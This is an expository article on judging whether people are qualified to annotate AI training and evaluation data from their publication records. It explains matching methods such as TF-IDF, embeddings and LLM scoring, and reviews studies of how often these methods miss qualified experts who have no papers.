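# Inferring annotators' qualifications from their publications, and the experts such records miss

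## What makes an annotator qualified, and why look at publications?

An annotator, also called a labeller, is a person who answers, labels or grades the items that developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. Some annotators mark which of two chatbot replies is better. Others tag names in a text, score translations, write model answers, or check each claim in a generated legal memo. Any attentive reader of the language can do much of this work, but the rest requires someone who knows the subject, and the developer has to find out who does. One easy way is to look at what people have published. For example, a person who wrote a paper on a certain protein can probably judge an answer about that protein. Developers go wrong when they also treat people without such a paper as unqualified, because those people may know the protein just as well. Most measurements of how well publications indicate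 expertise come from two older practices, assigning peer reviewers to manuscripts and finding experts inside organisations, and only a few come from AI annotation.

### Why some tasks need specialists

For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 2,177 questions from people working in 32 fields. One question describes a woman with an oesophageal tumour and asks for the cancer's stage and the recommended treatments. Another asks which exercises suit a singing class with a teenager who has puberphonia, a voice that stays high after puberty. Several AI systems answered the questions, and the people who had asked them judged the answers sentence by sentence. A layperson could have checked whether the sentences were fluent, and perhaps whether the links worked, but not whether the cancer staging was right. Malaviya and colleagues add that researchers rarely run such evaluations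 because they take so much time and money.

The need for qualified annotators grows as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR grades a task's difficulty by how long human testers take to finish it. In its original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR has now added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Someone who would need several days to do a task can seldom check a model's work on it quickly, and someone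 who couldn't do the task may be unable to check the work even with unlimited time.

Qualified annotators are less necessary when a program can verify the answer, but open-ended work still depends on them. In one of the tests that Newsroom America describes, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers found none of the results useful. Probably only people who design evaluations for a living could have made that judgment. In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so using models as graders may not make up for a shortage of human judges.

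METR also runs short of specialists when it needs people to compare models with. The people it hires to attempt its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Even so, no human attempt succeeded on some tasks, and METR had to estimate how long a person would take on them, as the pseudonymous forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) notes in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Another forum post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, roughly estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and easily cost over a million dollars. These people do tasks rather than grade them, and grading is usually quicker. The claim that fewer people can now check what models produce is therefore inferred from the length and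 kind of the tasks, not from a count of qualified people, though the inference seems fairly safe.

### Qualified for what?

An annotator is qualified for a task if they can judge an item correctly at the standard the task requires. Qualification is specific to the task and does not rank people overall. An oncologist who can stage a tumour is not thereby qualified to judge advice about a singing class. The required standard matters as much as the subject. Choosing the clearer of two summaries of a drug trial takes much less expertise than confirming every dosage in them, so many people are qualified only to choose the clearer summary.

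Nobody can observe this relation directly before the work starts, so developers rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what they want to know. The usual proxies fall into four kinds.

| Evidence | Cost to the developer | How well others can verify it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials: degrees, licences, jobs held | Low | Well, through the university, licensing body or employer | The exact topic; people who taught themselves |
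| Tests on sample items | High | Very well, since the developer sees the performance | Whatever the sample leaves out; good people who refuse to sit a test |
| Self-reported expertise: a person's own rating of their ability to judge an item | Almost nothing | Poorly | Gaps that people do not know they have, or prefer not to mention |
| Past work: papers, patents, code | Low if the work is public | Well as to its existence, less well as to who did what | Knowledge that never became a public document |

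Credentials are broad. Malaviya and colleagues required participants to have formal education in a field and at least three years' work in it. A dermatologist would meet that requirement for medicine and still be a poor judge of the tumour question. Malaviya and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving people answers to their own questions, which matched the topic to the person. The match was still imperfect, because participants could ask about subjects they were curious about but might not be able to judge.

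Tests come closest to measuring qualification itself, but they need items with answers that someone trustworthy has already settled. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) produced trusted descriptions of 72 annotation tasks from 41 research papers. At least two people read each paper and discussed their disagreements, and they called in a third reader when they could not agree. The work cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 a task. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used the descriptions to test language models, but a developer who wanted to test human applicants on such material would pay about as much for the answer key. On the hardest subjects, only a qualified person can write the test, so the developer must find one before testing anyone else.

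Unlike the other proxies, self-report can cover knowledge that no institution or journal recorded, and it can be about the exact item at hand ("could you tell whether this proof is correct?"). But applicants for paid work have a reason to say yes even if they can't.

### Record and ability

Suppose 100 people apply to judge answers on one narrow subject, and 30 of them are qualified. The developer searches for a closely related paper by each applicant. The figures below are invented, but any such search sorts applicants into the same four cells.

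| | Qualified for the task | Not qualified for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching record** | 12 | 3 |
| **No matching record** | 18 | 67 |

The developer sees only the rows. Fifteen people have a matching paper, and if the developer accepts such a paper as evidence of ability, all fifteen become known-qualified. Three of them are false positives, unqualified people whom the system treats as qualified. One of the three may have run the statistics for a paper whose subject they never learned. "Known" here means that accepted evidence exists, not that the evidence is infallible.

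The other 85 people have no matching paper, and they should be labeled "qualification unknown" because nobody has observed evidence either way. A person is known-unqualified only if there is evidence against them, such as failing a fair test on the task or repeatedly misjudging items with settled answers. A search for papers produces no such evidence, so it can move someone from unknown to known-qualified but never to known-unqualified. A developer who rejects all 85 as unqualified wrongly rejects 18 qualified people (false negatives), which is more good judges than the search found.

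An empty search lowers the chance that a random applicant is qualified a little, from 30% to 18 in 85, or about 21%. The size of the drop depends on how reliably qualified people in that field publish. If 29 of the 30 qualified applicants had written a matching paper, only one of the 68 applicants without a record would be qualified, and an empty search would be strong evidence that an applicant was unqualified. To work out the drop, the developer needs to know how often qualified people leave no record, which a list of publications cannot show.

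Two imaginary applicants want to judge answers about why lithium-ion batteries lose capacity in the cold. Ines wrote a paper on that subject during her doctorate, and a search finds it. Paul spent nine years running the same kind of experiment in a car maker's battery laboratory, but the company never released his reports. He may well be the better judge, yet the search returns nothing for him, just as it would for someone who has never handled a battery. Ines is therefore known-qualified, while Paul's qualification is unknown until somebody asks him a question about batteries. Employer secrecy is one of several reasons a record can be missing.

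### What researchers mean by "expert"

The research literature has not settled who counts as an expert. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on machine-learning systems, found by searching titles for terms such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". In 51 of them, they found no explicit criterion for the experts or non-experts engaged. They then tried to infer one from the details, but 29 papers had no details they could use. In one case where they could infer something, the "experts in biology" who tested a system were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

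The stated or implied basis for treating someone as an expert was most often a job (31 papers), education or certification (30), or time spent working in a field or with a tool (20), and a paper could fall under more than one category. Díaz and Smith's scheme has no category for publications. That may partly reflect the sample, which goes back to the 1990s and includes much work on older kinds of system, where the experts were typically doctors and engineers. Still, it suggests that requiring publications is a fairly specialised practice, more usual when annotators are judging research.

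The audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues is larger and more recent, covering 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 on natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Authors reported something about annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%.

The 86.5% differs from the 51 papers out of 112 partly because the two teams searched different literatures by different methods, and probably also because they asked different questions. An author can report an annotator's level of expertise in a word or two without explaining the basis for it, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues note that papers tend to identify annotators only in broad terms. The 86.5% should also be treated with some caution because a language model extracted the details. The model agreed with the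 trusted descriptions about as well as human readers agreed with each other, but expertise was among the categories on which the human readers agreed less. Studies that used people to evaluate model output also reported less about their methods than studies that used them to build datasets.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues do not treat a missing detail as proof that the practice was missing. A paper that doesn't mention training may still have used well-trained annotators. The same caution should apply to people without publications, who may still be qualified.

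### A publication-based entry rule

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LMR-BENCH*, provide a clear example of hiring by academic record. Their benchmark tests whether AI models can rebuild missing pieces of code from published research on language models. For human evaluation they describe a panel of 30 specialists, each of whom had to meet at least two of these conditions:

- a PhD, or several peer-reviewed publications in a relevant discipline;
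- at least two first-authored papers at leading conferences or journals in the past five years;
- service as a reviewer for such a venue, or comparable research standing as shown by citations and scholarly record.

Someone can qualify under the rule with a PhD and some reviewing experience but no first-authored work, or with enough publications but no doctorate. Every way to qualify, however, depends on academic research. A software engineer who has spent ten years turning research papers into working code, but has no doctorate, papers or reviewing experience, meets none of the conditions, even though that work is very nearly the annotators' task.

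Yan and colleagues had good reason to want people who read research papers fluently, and a rule that anyone can apply from a CV is useful when annotating a single paper takes about five hours. But they report that annotators who passed the rule still often marked unfamiliar but plausible code as logically correct even when its output was wrong. The evaluators spent around ten minutes on each piece of code, so haste, as well as gaps in knowledge, may explain some of these errors.

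### The case for publications

Publications are convenient evidence of an annotator's qualifications because at least their titles and abstracts are usually public. A developer can search them before contacting anyone and without asking an employer for permission. The search takes little effort even across thousands of people, because software can compare the text of a task with the text of their papers.

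Publications are also specific. A chemistry degree covers a wide range of topics, while a paper on how lithium deposits form below freezing shows that its author has worked on a problem close to the question about cold batteries. Among the proxies that are easy to collect, only self-report can be as precise, but the developer has to take the applicant's word for it.

A paper is also harder to inflate than an answer on a form. An applicant can tick "expert" in a second, but getting a paper into a reviewed journal usually takes months of work on the subject and the approval of independent reviewers. Some people do pad their publication records, and someone named in the middle of a long author list may have made only a small or purely technical contribution. A developer can often check this by asking the applicant which part of the work was theirs, which is much easier when there is a specific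 paper to ask about.

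## How does a system turn a publication record into a judgement of expertise?

Software that matches people to tasks through their papers collects each person's papers, turns the papers and the task into numbers, scores how similar each person's papers are to the task, ranks the people by score, and applies a cut-off. Engineers built most of these systems to find reviewers for manuscripts. A developer who uses one to find annotators enters the question to be judged instead of a manuscript. A question is usually much shorter, so the software has less text to compare.

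None of the six steps tests whether a person can do the task. Cifariello, Ferragina and Ponza (2019), in *WISER*, describe expertise as tacit knowledge, which people carry in their minds and a system can reach only through documents. Balog, Azzopardi and de Rijke (2008), in *A language modeling framework for expert finding*, state the assumption this requires, which is that the appearance of a person's name together with the words of a topic is evidence that the person knows the topic. Their models use no other definition of an expert.

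### Collecting the papers

Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues (2026), in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers*, compared matching methods on 379 astronomers who reviewed applications for telescope time at the European Southern Observatory. They searched an astronomy database for each reviewer's name and took up to 25 abstracts from the past five years. The average reviewer had 22 abstracts. Only two had none, and a ten-year search found papers for one of them. Few groups of potential annotators would have such a full record, since publishing is part of the job for astronomers who apply for telescope time.

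Even in that database, an estimated 52% of the groups that share a surname and first initial are ambiguous. The software may create a false positive by giving one J. Smith another's papers, or a false negative by splitting one person's papers between two identities. *Retrieve-then-Disambiguate* (Amado Olivo, Petrecca and Kerzendorf, 2026) groups authors by surname and first initial, then uses the full name and the content of each paper to separate the people within a group.

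OpenReview, which many machine-learning conferences use to manage submissions, avoids much of the problem because people keep their own profiles there. Reviewers can exclude papers that no longer reflect their expertise, and organisers can give some kinds of publication more weight than others, according to OpenReview's guide *How to Compute Affinity Scores Manually*. The documentation for its matching software, *Paper-reviewer affinity modeling for OpenReview*, also describes settings that ignore papers before a chosen date or keep only the most recent few. These settings keep profiles current, but they can also remove the only paper that shows someone's knowledge of a subject, and the software then treats that person as if they had never written it.

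### Comparing words: TF-IDF

The simplest widely used way to turn text into numbers is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives each word in a document a weight, which is higher if the word occurs often in that document and lower if it occurs in many other documents. Amado Olivo and colleagues use this version:

weight of a word = (times it occurs in the document) × IDF

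IDF = ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1

Here N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word like "results" occurs in nearly every abstract, so its IDF is close to 1, while a rare technical term has a much higher IDF.

Each document is now a list of weights, or vector, with one entry for every word in the collection. The system compares two vectors by cosine similarity. It multiplies the two weights for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the vectors:

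similarity = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

where q is the vector for the question and r is the vector for the person's papers. Dividing by the lengths stops people from scoring higher merely because they have written more words. With TF-IDF the result runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose a developer needs someone to judge answers about treatment after a heart attack. Amina, a cardiologist, has written a paper called "Therapy after myocardial infarction", which is the medical name for a heart attack. Ben, a psychologist, has written "Treatment of a panic attack". To keep the arithmetic short, let the titles stand for the whole papers. Once the software drops common words such as "after" and "of", three short documents remain:

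- the question: treatment, heart, attack
- Amina: therapy, myocardial, infarction
- Ben: treatment, panic, attack

"Treatment" and "attack" occur in two of the three documents, so each has a weight of ln(4/3) + 1, or 1.288. Every other word occurs in one document and has a weight of ln(4/2) + 1, or 1.693. Ben shares two words with the question, so the top of the fraction is 1.288² + 1.288², about 3.32. Both vectors have a length of √(1.693² + 1.288² + 1.288²), about 2.49, so Ben's similarity score is 3.32 / 2.49², or 0.54. Amina shares no words with the question, so her score is 0. The system therefore ranks Ben, a psychologist, above Amina, a cardiologist, for a question about heart attacks.

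Amado Olivo and colleagues also count pairs of neighbouring words, so "white dwarf" (a kind of dead star) becomes its own term. Pairs would lower Ben's score, because "panic attack" doesn't match "heart attack", but they wouldn't help Amina. Longer texts would help her more, because her full abstract would probably contain "heart" or "treatment". In the telescope data, fewer than 1% of the TF-IDF scores were zero. With abstracts, a synonym usually lowers a good candidate's score without reducing it to zero. Synonyms are a greater risk in annotation if the questions are short and use everyday words for things that specialists call something else.

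### Comparing meanings: topic models and embeddings

Topic models handle synonyms by comparing subjects. The best known is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The software infers the topics by finding words that tend to occur in the same documents. If many papers use both "infarction" and "heart", the two words will probably end up in the same topic, and Amina will match the question through that topic.

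*A network approach to expertise retrieval based on path similarity* (Li, Verginer and colleagues, 2020) describes several weaknesses of LDA. Someone must choose the number of topics in advance. Too few may merge cardiology with the rest of medicine, and too many may break it into fragments. The topics have no names, so a person has to guess what each one is about from a list of words. LDA also doesn't model authors, so the usual workaround is to join all of a person's papers into one long document.

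A newer approach uses text embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns each passage into a fixed-length vector, placing passages with similar meanings close together. SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, learned to do this from citations. Each training example contained three papers: a starting paper, a paper it cites, and a third paper that the cited one cites but the starting one does not. The model learned to put the first two close together and the third further away. Once trained, it needs only a paper's title and abstract. SPECTER2 works similarly but learned from more papers in more fields. OpenReview recommends combining it with SciNCL, a related model that treats papers as similar if they are close together in the citation network, even if neither cites the other.

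An embedding model would very likely place Amina's paper near the question, because it tolerates different wording. But that tolerance can also hide distinctions that matter to specialists. Amado Olivo and colleagues suggest that embeddings blur the differences between narrow subfields of astronomy, whereas TF-IDF benefits from exact terms such as "Type Ia", a class of exploding star. For annotation, the better choice probably depends on whether the questions use specialists' vocabulary.

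Two other methods use language models but still assess a person's expertise by what their papers are about. Amado Olivo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each reviewer's abstracts and an application, and asked it for a score from 0 to 100. The RATE system of Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) condenses recent publications into keywords before comparing them.

### One profile or separate papers

Most people have written more than one paper, so a system has to combine the evidence. Balog and colleagues describe two classic models. The profile model pools all of a person's documents into a single description and compares it with the question. The document model first finds documents relevant to the question and then credits the people connected with them:

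person's score = sum over documents of (relevance of the document × strength of its link to the person)

The two models can rate the same person differently. If Lena has written one paper on recycling batteries and another on how cold damages roads, her pooled profile contains both "battery" and "cold", so it matches a question about batteries in the cold, although neither paper deals with that. The document model gives her a low score because neither paper is very relevant. But a pooled profile can identify someone whose knowledge of a subject is spread thinly over many papers.

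The document model's result also depends on how it counts the links. A person's score grows with each additional paper if every link counts as 1, but the sum becomes an average if a person's links must add up to 1. This choice can reverse a ranking. For the first section's question about cold batteries, suppose that Ines moved on to solar cells after her doctorate. Tom studies charging stations for electric cars. Kai is a statistician who analysed the measurements for one paper on cold batteries but never learned the chemistry. The similarity scores below are invented.

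| Candidate | Similarity of each paper to the question | Sum | Average | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | one at 0.90, nine at 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Tom | ten at 0.30 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Kai | one at 0.90, nineteen at 0.10 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Averaging ranks Tom first, although he has never written about the subject. Ines would have scored 0.90 if she had stopped publishing after her doctorate. Her nine papers on solar cells took away most of that score, although she knew no less about batteries after writing them. Adding up the scores is even worse for her, because Tom and Kai get credit for producing more work that is loosely related or unrelated.

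Taking only the best match fixes this. Ines scores 0.90 however varied her later career is. OpenReview's software uses the best match by default and offers the average as an alternative. But using the best match produces more false positives, such as Kai, who also scores 0.90. People with long publication lists also have more chances of a misleading match. If each irrelevant paper independently had a 2% chance of looking relevant, someone with five such papers would have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, and someone with 100 would have about an 87% chance.

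There are compromises between the two. Zhao, Anand and Sharma (2022), in *Reviewer Recommendations Using Document Vector Embeddings and a Publisher Database*, discard papers whose similarity is below a threshold and combine the rest:

person's score = (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the remaining similarities and p is a number that the designer picks. When p is 1, the formula simply adds them up. As p rises, the highest score dominates. For instance, two papers at 0.9 and 0.6 give 1.5 when p is 1 but only 0.92 when p is 5. As p falls towards zero, the ranking approaches a simple count of the papers above the threshold. Prophy's *How our similarity algorithm solves the reviewer relevance problem* describes a commercial system with a similar aim, which gives the most similar papers most of the weight. The company's objection to using only the best match is that a master's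 student who co-authored one paper under a professor would look as expert as a postdoctoral researcher with 30.

No value of p puts Ines ahead of Kai, though. With a threshold of 0.5 they tie, and with no threshold Kai ranks higher because he has written more. They differ in what each contributed to a paper, which the paper's text does not show.

### Authors as experts on their own papers

A developer can skip similarity scores if the task concerns a particular paper, because its authors are obvious candidates. Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) built *PeerQA*, a set of test questions for AI systems, in this way. They extracted questions from peer reviews, used a language model to rewrite them so that they made sense on their own, and emailed each paper's authors. Authors who agreed to help could correct or reject a question, mark it as unanswerable from the paper, highlight the relevant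 passages, and write an answer.

Having written a paper is probably the best evidence that someone is qualified to answer questions about it. Even so, when Baumgärtner and colleagues asked researchers to volunteer answers about their own papers, the written answers varied a lot in quality. The team had only brief contact with the volunteers and found it difficult to hold them all to one standard. Availability was a bigger problem, because the team got answers to only 579 of 12,546 usable questions, from 208 papers. For five papers from a 2016 conference, they could not reach the authors, so a senior professor of language processing on the team answered the questions instead. This was sensible, and it shows that a rule accepting only authors would exclude people who are qualified to answer questions about papers they did not write.

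Ebrahimi, Salamat and colleagues (2025), in *exHarmony*, extend the shortcut from answering questions about a paper to reviewing it. They reason that a paper's authors would be its best reviewers if they hadn't written it. A matching system can therefore be tested without asking anyone about their expertise: show it a new paper without the names, and see whether it finds the authors from their earlier work. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with 7,944 computer science papers from March 2024, using a collection of about 1.2 million earlier papers. They prepared three lists of suitable reviewers for each paper:

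- its authors;
- the authors of every paper it cites;
- the authors of the ten cited papers most similar to it.

The second list is longer but less reliable, since a paper on heart disease may cite the inventors of a statistical test who know nothing about the disease. The third list is meant to exclude such people. Ebrahimi and colleagues also made a stricter version of each list, limited to "established" authors with at least 15 publications in the dataset, because some early-career co-authors may not be ready to review alone.

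These lists are convenient for comparing software, but they are weak evidence about individuals. Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem* that a system can be good at recognising who wrote a paper but poor at estimating who else could review it. People reuse their own phrases, for example, so a system may identify an author from their vocabulary, which shows little about what else they understand. The lists also leave out most of the people who could review a paper, since someone can understand a paper without having written it or been cited in it.

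The test set has another gap. Ebrahimi and colleagues began with 9,771 papers but had to drop the 1,827 for which no author had earlier work in the collection, because the software would have had nothing to search for. By their own reasoning, the people who wrote those papers were suitable reviewers too, so the test leaves out almost a fifth of the papers because their authors had no record.

### What a joint paper shows about each author

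Balog and de Rijke observe in *Associating People and Documents* that all expert-finding models need an estimate of how strongly a document is linked to a person. The link is clear for a paper with one author. A paper with several authors shows that the team together had the necessary knowledge, but any one member may have had only part of it.

Suppose that Ines and Kai wrote the cold-battery paper together, with Ines doing the chemistry and Kai the statistics. Li and colleagues review several ways to divide the credit. The simplest gives both authors full credit for everything, so the system wrongly counts Kai as an expert on battery chemistry and Ines as an expert on statistics. Equal shares halve the credit, but each author still gets as much for chemistry as for statistics. A third method divides credit by the order of names or by each author's role. How well this works depends on the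 field's customs. In fields that list authors alphabetically, such as much of mathematics, the order doesn't show who did what.

Citations can help divide credit between a paper's authors. If later papers that cite the battery paper also tend to cite Ines's other work, she receives a larger share. Li and colleagues object that a new paper has no citations, so its authors start with equal shares, which then change from year to year even though the work is finished. They propose using each author's earlier publications instead. If Kai has published on statistics before and Ines on batteries, each receives credit mainly for their own subject.

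This would tell Ines and Kai apart, but publication data alone cannot settle cases involving newcomers or people who learn a new field while working on a project. If the battery paper was Ines's first, she has no earlier work to connect her to the chemistry. If Kai had spent two years in the laboratory and come to understand the chemistry well, his earlier papers would still identify him only as a statistician.

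### Applying the cut-off

A conference can often assign reviewers from the ranking alone, because it has to find someone to review every paper. The telescope scheme, for example, assigned ten reviewers to each application, whatever the scores. A developer choosing annotators has to accept or reject each applicant. One option is to accept a fixed number from the top of the list, which will include poor matches if the pool is weak and reject good ones if it is strong. The other is to set a minimum score.

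The same minimum score means different things under different methods. In the telescope data, the highest TF-IDF score for any reviewer-application pair was 0.50, and the lowest SPECTER2 score was 0.75. A cut-off of 0.6 would therefore have rejected all 164,865 pairs under TF-IDF and accepted them all under SPECTER2. A developer has to set the cut-off separately for each method, preferably by checking it against people whose ability is already known.

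Even a well-chosen cut-off discards information. *Into the Unknown* (2023) starts by observing that these scores are noisy proxies for the quality of a match. If the minimum is 0.50, people scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are practically equal, yet only the second is accepted. The person at 0.49 is also rejected just like someone at 0.02. Zhao and colleagues' formula similarly discards information before the ranking begins, by giving a score of exactly 0 to anyone without a paper above the threshold.

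A person with no papers has a vector of length zero, and cosine similarity divides by that length, so their score is undefined. A programmer has to decide what to store instead, and 0 is the easy choice. OpenReview's guide says that uploading scores returns a list of users without profiles or publications, and advises organisers to remove these users or remind them to sign up. That may be reasonable at a conference, where reviewers are usually expected to have published. But a developer who stores 0 and applies a cut-off of 0.50 to TF-IDF scores will accept Ben and reject Amina for the question about heart attacks. The same cut-off will reject Paul for the question about batteries, since his stored score is 0.

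## How often do these systems match people correctly?

Matching systems do much better than chance, but they still make many mistakes. When a researcher could review one paper well and another hardly at all, the best system that Stelmakh and colleagues tested scored the wrong paper higher about one time in eight, and the worst did so three times in ten. In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to accept or reject reviewers outright, and it was wrong for 28% of the person-paper pairs in their test. Nearly all such figures come from people who have published, so they can't show how many qualified people have no record for a system to find.

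### Ratings of papers people had read

Stelmakh and colleagues asked 58 computer scientists to recall five to ten papers they had read in the past year but not written. The participants rated how well they could review each paper, from 1 (not qualified) to 5 (able to evaluate every aspect), in steps of 0.25. They gave 477 ratings of 463 papers. Someone who has read a paper is well placed to know whether they could follow its methods, which may not be clear from the title alone.

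The instructions also encouraged participants to think of papers that the software might match to the wrong people, such as a paper on how information spreads through social networks. A program might match it to a specialist in information theory, who may know little about social networks.

Each system compared the papers with the participant's 20 most recent publications, using only titles and abstracts except where marked in the table. A system made an error if it gave the higher score to the paper that the participant had rated lower. In an easy pair, the participant had rated one paper at least 4 and the other at most 2. In a hard pair, both ratings were at least 4 but different. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50% for both kinds of pair.

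| System | Errors on easy pairs | Errors on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo, a general-purpose language model | 30% | 43% |
| The Association for Computational Linguistics' own system | 22% | 38% |
| TF-IDF | 20% | 38% |
| TF-IDF with full texts | 16% | 36% |
| SPECTER | 15% | 43% |
| SPECTER+MFR, which gives each paper several vectors | 12% | 40% |

For annotation, errors on the easy pairs matter more, because they could give an annotator an item they don't understand. Someone who rates both papers at 4 or above could probably judge either, so an error between those two does little harm.

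To compare systems with a single number, Stelmakh and colleagues weighted each error by its size:

loss = (sum of the rating gaps in wrongly ordered pairs) / (sum of the rating gaps in all pairs)

If someone rates three papers 5, 4 and 1, the gaps between pairs of ratings are 1, 3 and 4, which add up to 8. A system that swaps only the top two papers has a loss of 1/8, or 0.125, while one that swaps only the bottom two has a loss of 3/8, or 0.375. A tie counts as half an error, so giving every paper the same score produces a loss of 0.5.

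TF-IDF's loss was 0.33 with titles alone, 0.27 with abstracts added, and 0.24 with full texts. The gain from abstracts is fairly certain, but the gain from full texts is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 0.09 to a deterioration of 0.03. With full texts, TF-IDF matched SPECTER+MFR, which could not use them. In a 2025 revision, Stelmakh and colleagues found that the newer SPECTER2 did best on titles and abstracts, but no better than TF-IDF with full texts. TF-IDF also improved with longer publication lists, but only up to about eight recent papers per person.

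The sample is small and unrepresentative. About 40% of the participants were at Carnegie Mellon University, where most of the research team worked, and 45% were PhD students. The measured error rate was 12%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%. The task was probably harder than usual, because participants were asked for tricky papers and all chose them from their own broad field. It would be easier for software to tell a question about batteries from one about medieval law.

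The test also compares two papers for one person, whereas a developer usually compares two people for one item. Differences in how generously people rate themselves don't affect a comparison within one person. But a system could order each person's papers well and still choose poorly between people. All the participants had at least two publications, and the median was 20, so the error rates don't measure how well the systems match someone like Paul, the battery engineer whose reports were never released.

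### Finding the right astronomer

The telescope study by Amado Olivo and colleagues does compare people. Each team that applied for telescope time had to nominate one of its members to review other teams' applications. Over 90% of these reviewers were their team's lead applicant. For each of the 435 applications, the researchers ranked all 379 reviewers by how well their publications matched it and checked where the team's own nominee placed. A random ranking would put the nominee in the top 25 about 7% of the time.

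| Method | Nominee in top 25 | Nominee's median rank | Agreement with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 79.5% | 4 | 0.832 |
| SentenceTransformer, a general-purpose embedding model | 71.0% | 7 | 0.827 |
| Keywords chosen by the reviewers | 70.3% | 9 | 0.789 |
| SPECTER2 | 63.4% | 10 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.5% | 24 | 0.811 |
| LDA | 50.3% | 24 | 0.798 |

TF-IDF did best, but it left the nominee out of the top 25 for about one application in five. The omitted nominees almost certainly understood the application, since they had helped write it, but a developer who accepted only the top 25 would have rejected them.

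The last column uses a different test. Each application went to ten reviewers, who described themselves as experts, intermediates or non-experts on it. The researchers gave each expert 10 points, each intermediate 2 and each non-expert 0, and then checked whether a method ranked the experts first:

agreement = (sum of points / log₂(position + 1)) / (the highest sum that any order of the ten could give)

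On this measure, which gives a perfect order a score of 1, the gap between TF-IDF and GPT-4o mini is only 0.021, compared with 28 percentage points on the other measure.

The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the agreement scale is compressed. If five of the ten reviewers were experts and five were non-experts, a random order would average about 0.77, and even the worst possible order would score 0.54. The observatory had also picked the ten reviewers by matching keywords, so few of them would have been obviously unsuitable, which made the better methods' advantage harder to detect. This probably hurt the keyword method most, because the reviewers had already been selected for high keyword scores. Its last place is therefore weak evidence that keywords are a poor guide to expertise.

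The result for GPT-4o mini shows little about current language models. OpenAI released it in July 2024, almost two years before the study appeared, and it was small and cheap even then. Amado Olivo and colleagues chose it because they could not turn off the randomness in newer reasoning models' answers, which would have made the results hard to reproduce. They report that newer GPT models did about as well in exploratory tests. That is some evidence that the problem is not limited to one old model, but a formal comparison could come out differently, especially with better instructions. Stelmakh and colleagues also found, in the 2025 version of their study, that off-the-shelf language models did worse than specialised systems.

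Shorter records made every text-based method less accurate. With at most 12 papers from the past two years, instead of 25 from the past five, TF-IDF put the nominee in the top 25 for 72.0% of applications, SPECTER2 for 56.6% and LDA for 39.5%. With up to 50 papers from the past ten years, TF-IDF reached only 80.7%. A short record can therefore keep someone off the list, though extending a record beyond 25 recent papers adds little.

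### RATE: learning from keywords

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RATE*, collected a newer and larger set of self-ratings, called LR-Bench. They sampled 4,000 recent papers on AI and related subjects, used an embedding model to find people who had written something similar, and excluded the papers' authors and their past co-authors. They emailed the rest, asking each to rate their expertise on up to six papers after reading the titles and abstracts. About 400 people replied, giving 1,055 usable ratings.

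The ratings show that the search often matched a paper with people who had written something similar but were not experts on it. Only 43% of the ratings were 4 or 5, meaning the person could at least reproduce the paper's method and judge its technical details accurately. Another 9% were 1, meaning the person could not understand the paper's terminology or core logic. The search was deliberately broad, so a stricter one would probably have found a higher share of experts.

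Their matching system, RATE, builds a profile in three steps:

1. A language model extracts keywords from each paper the person published in the past two years.
2. The software joins the keywords into one list and keeps the duplicates, so a subject the person often writes about appears many times.
3. An embedding model turns the list into a vector and compares it with the vector for the new paper.

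Ines's one paper on cold batteries would therefore count for little beside her work on solar cells, and for nothing after two years.

RATE's embedding model learns without human ratings. For each paper, the software ranks reviewers by BM25, a word-matching formula related to TF-IDF. It treats the top reviewer as a good match and reviewers with about a third or a tenth of the top score as bad ones. The model learns to place the good match closer to the paper. It also learns from pairs of papers for one reviewer, placing the better-matched paper closer to the reviewer. This avoids the expense of collecting ratings, but the labels come from shared words, so the model never learns from a case in which someone was qualified and their papers didn't show it.

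RATE put 77.4% of pairs in the right order, averaged over LR-Bench and the data from Stelmakh and colleagues, compared with 75.2% for SPECTER2 and 71.5% for TF-IDF. Developers most need to compare two people for the same paper, and on those pairs RATE scored 76.9% and SPECTER2 74.1%. LR-Bench has only 214 such pairs, so RATE's lead is about six pairs.

Liu and colleagues also compared ways of combining a person's papers. With SPECTER2, scoring each person by their best-matching paper ordered 75.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.7% for averaging over all their papers. This supports judging Ines by her most relevant paper, though the choice made less than one percentage point of difference with SciNCL, a similar model.

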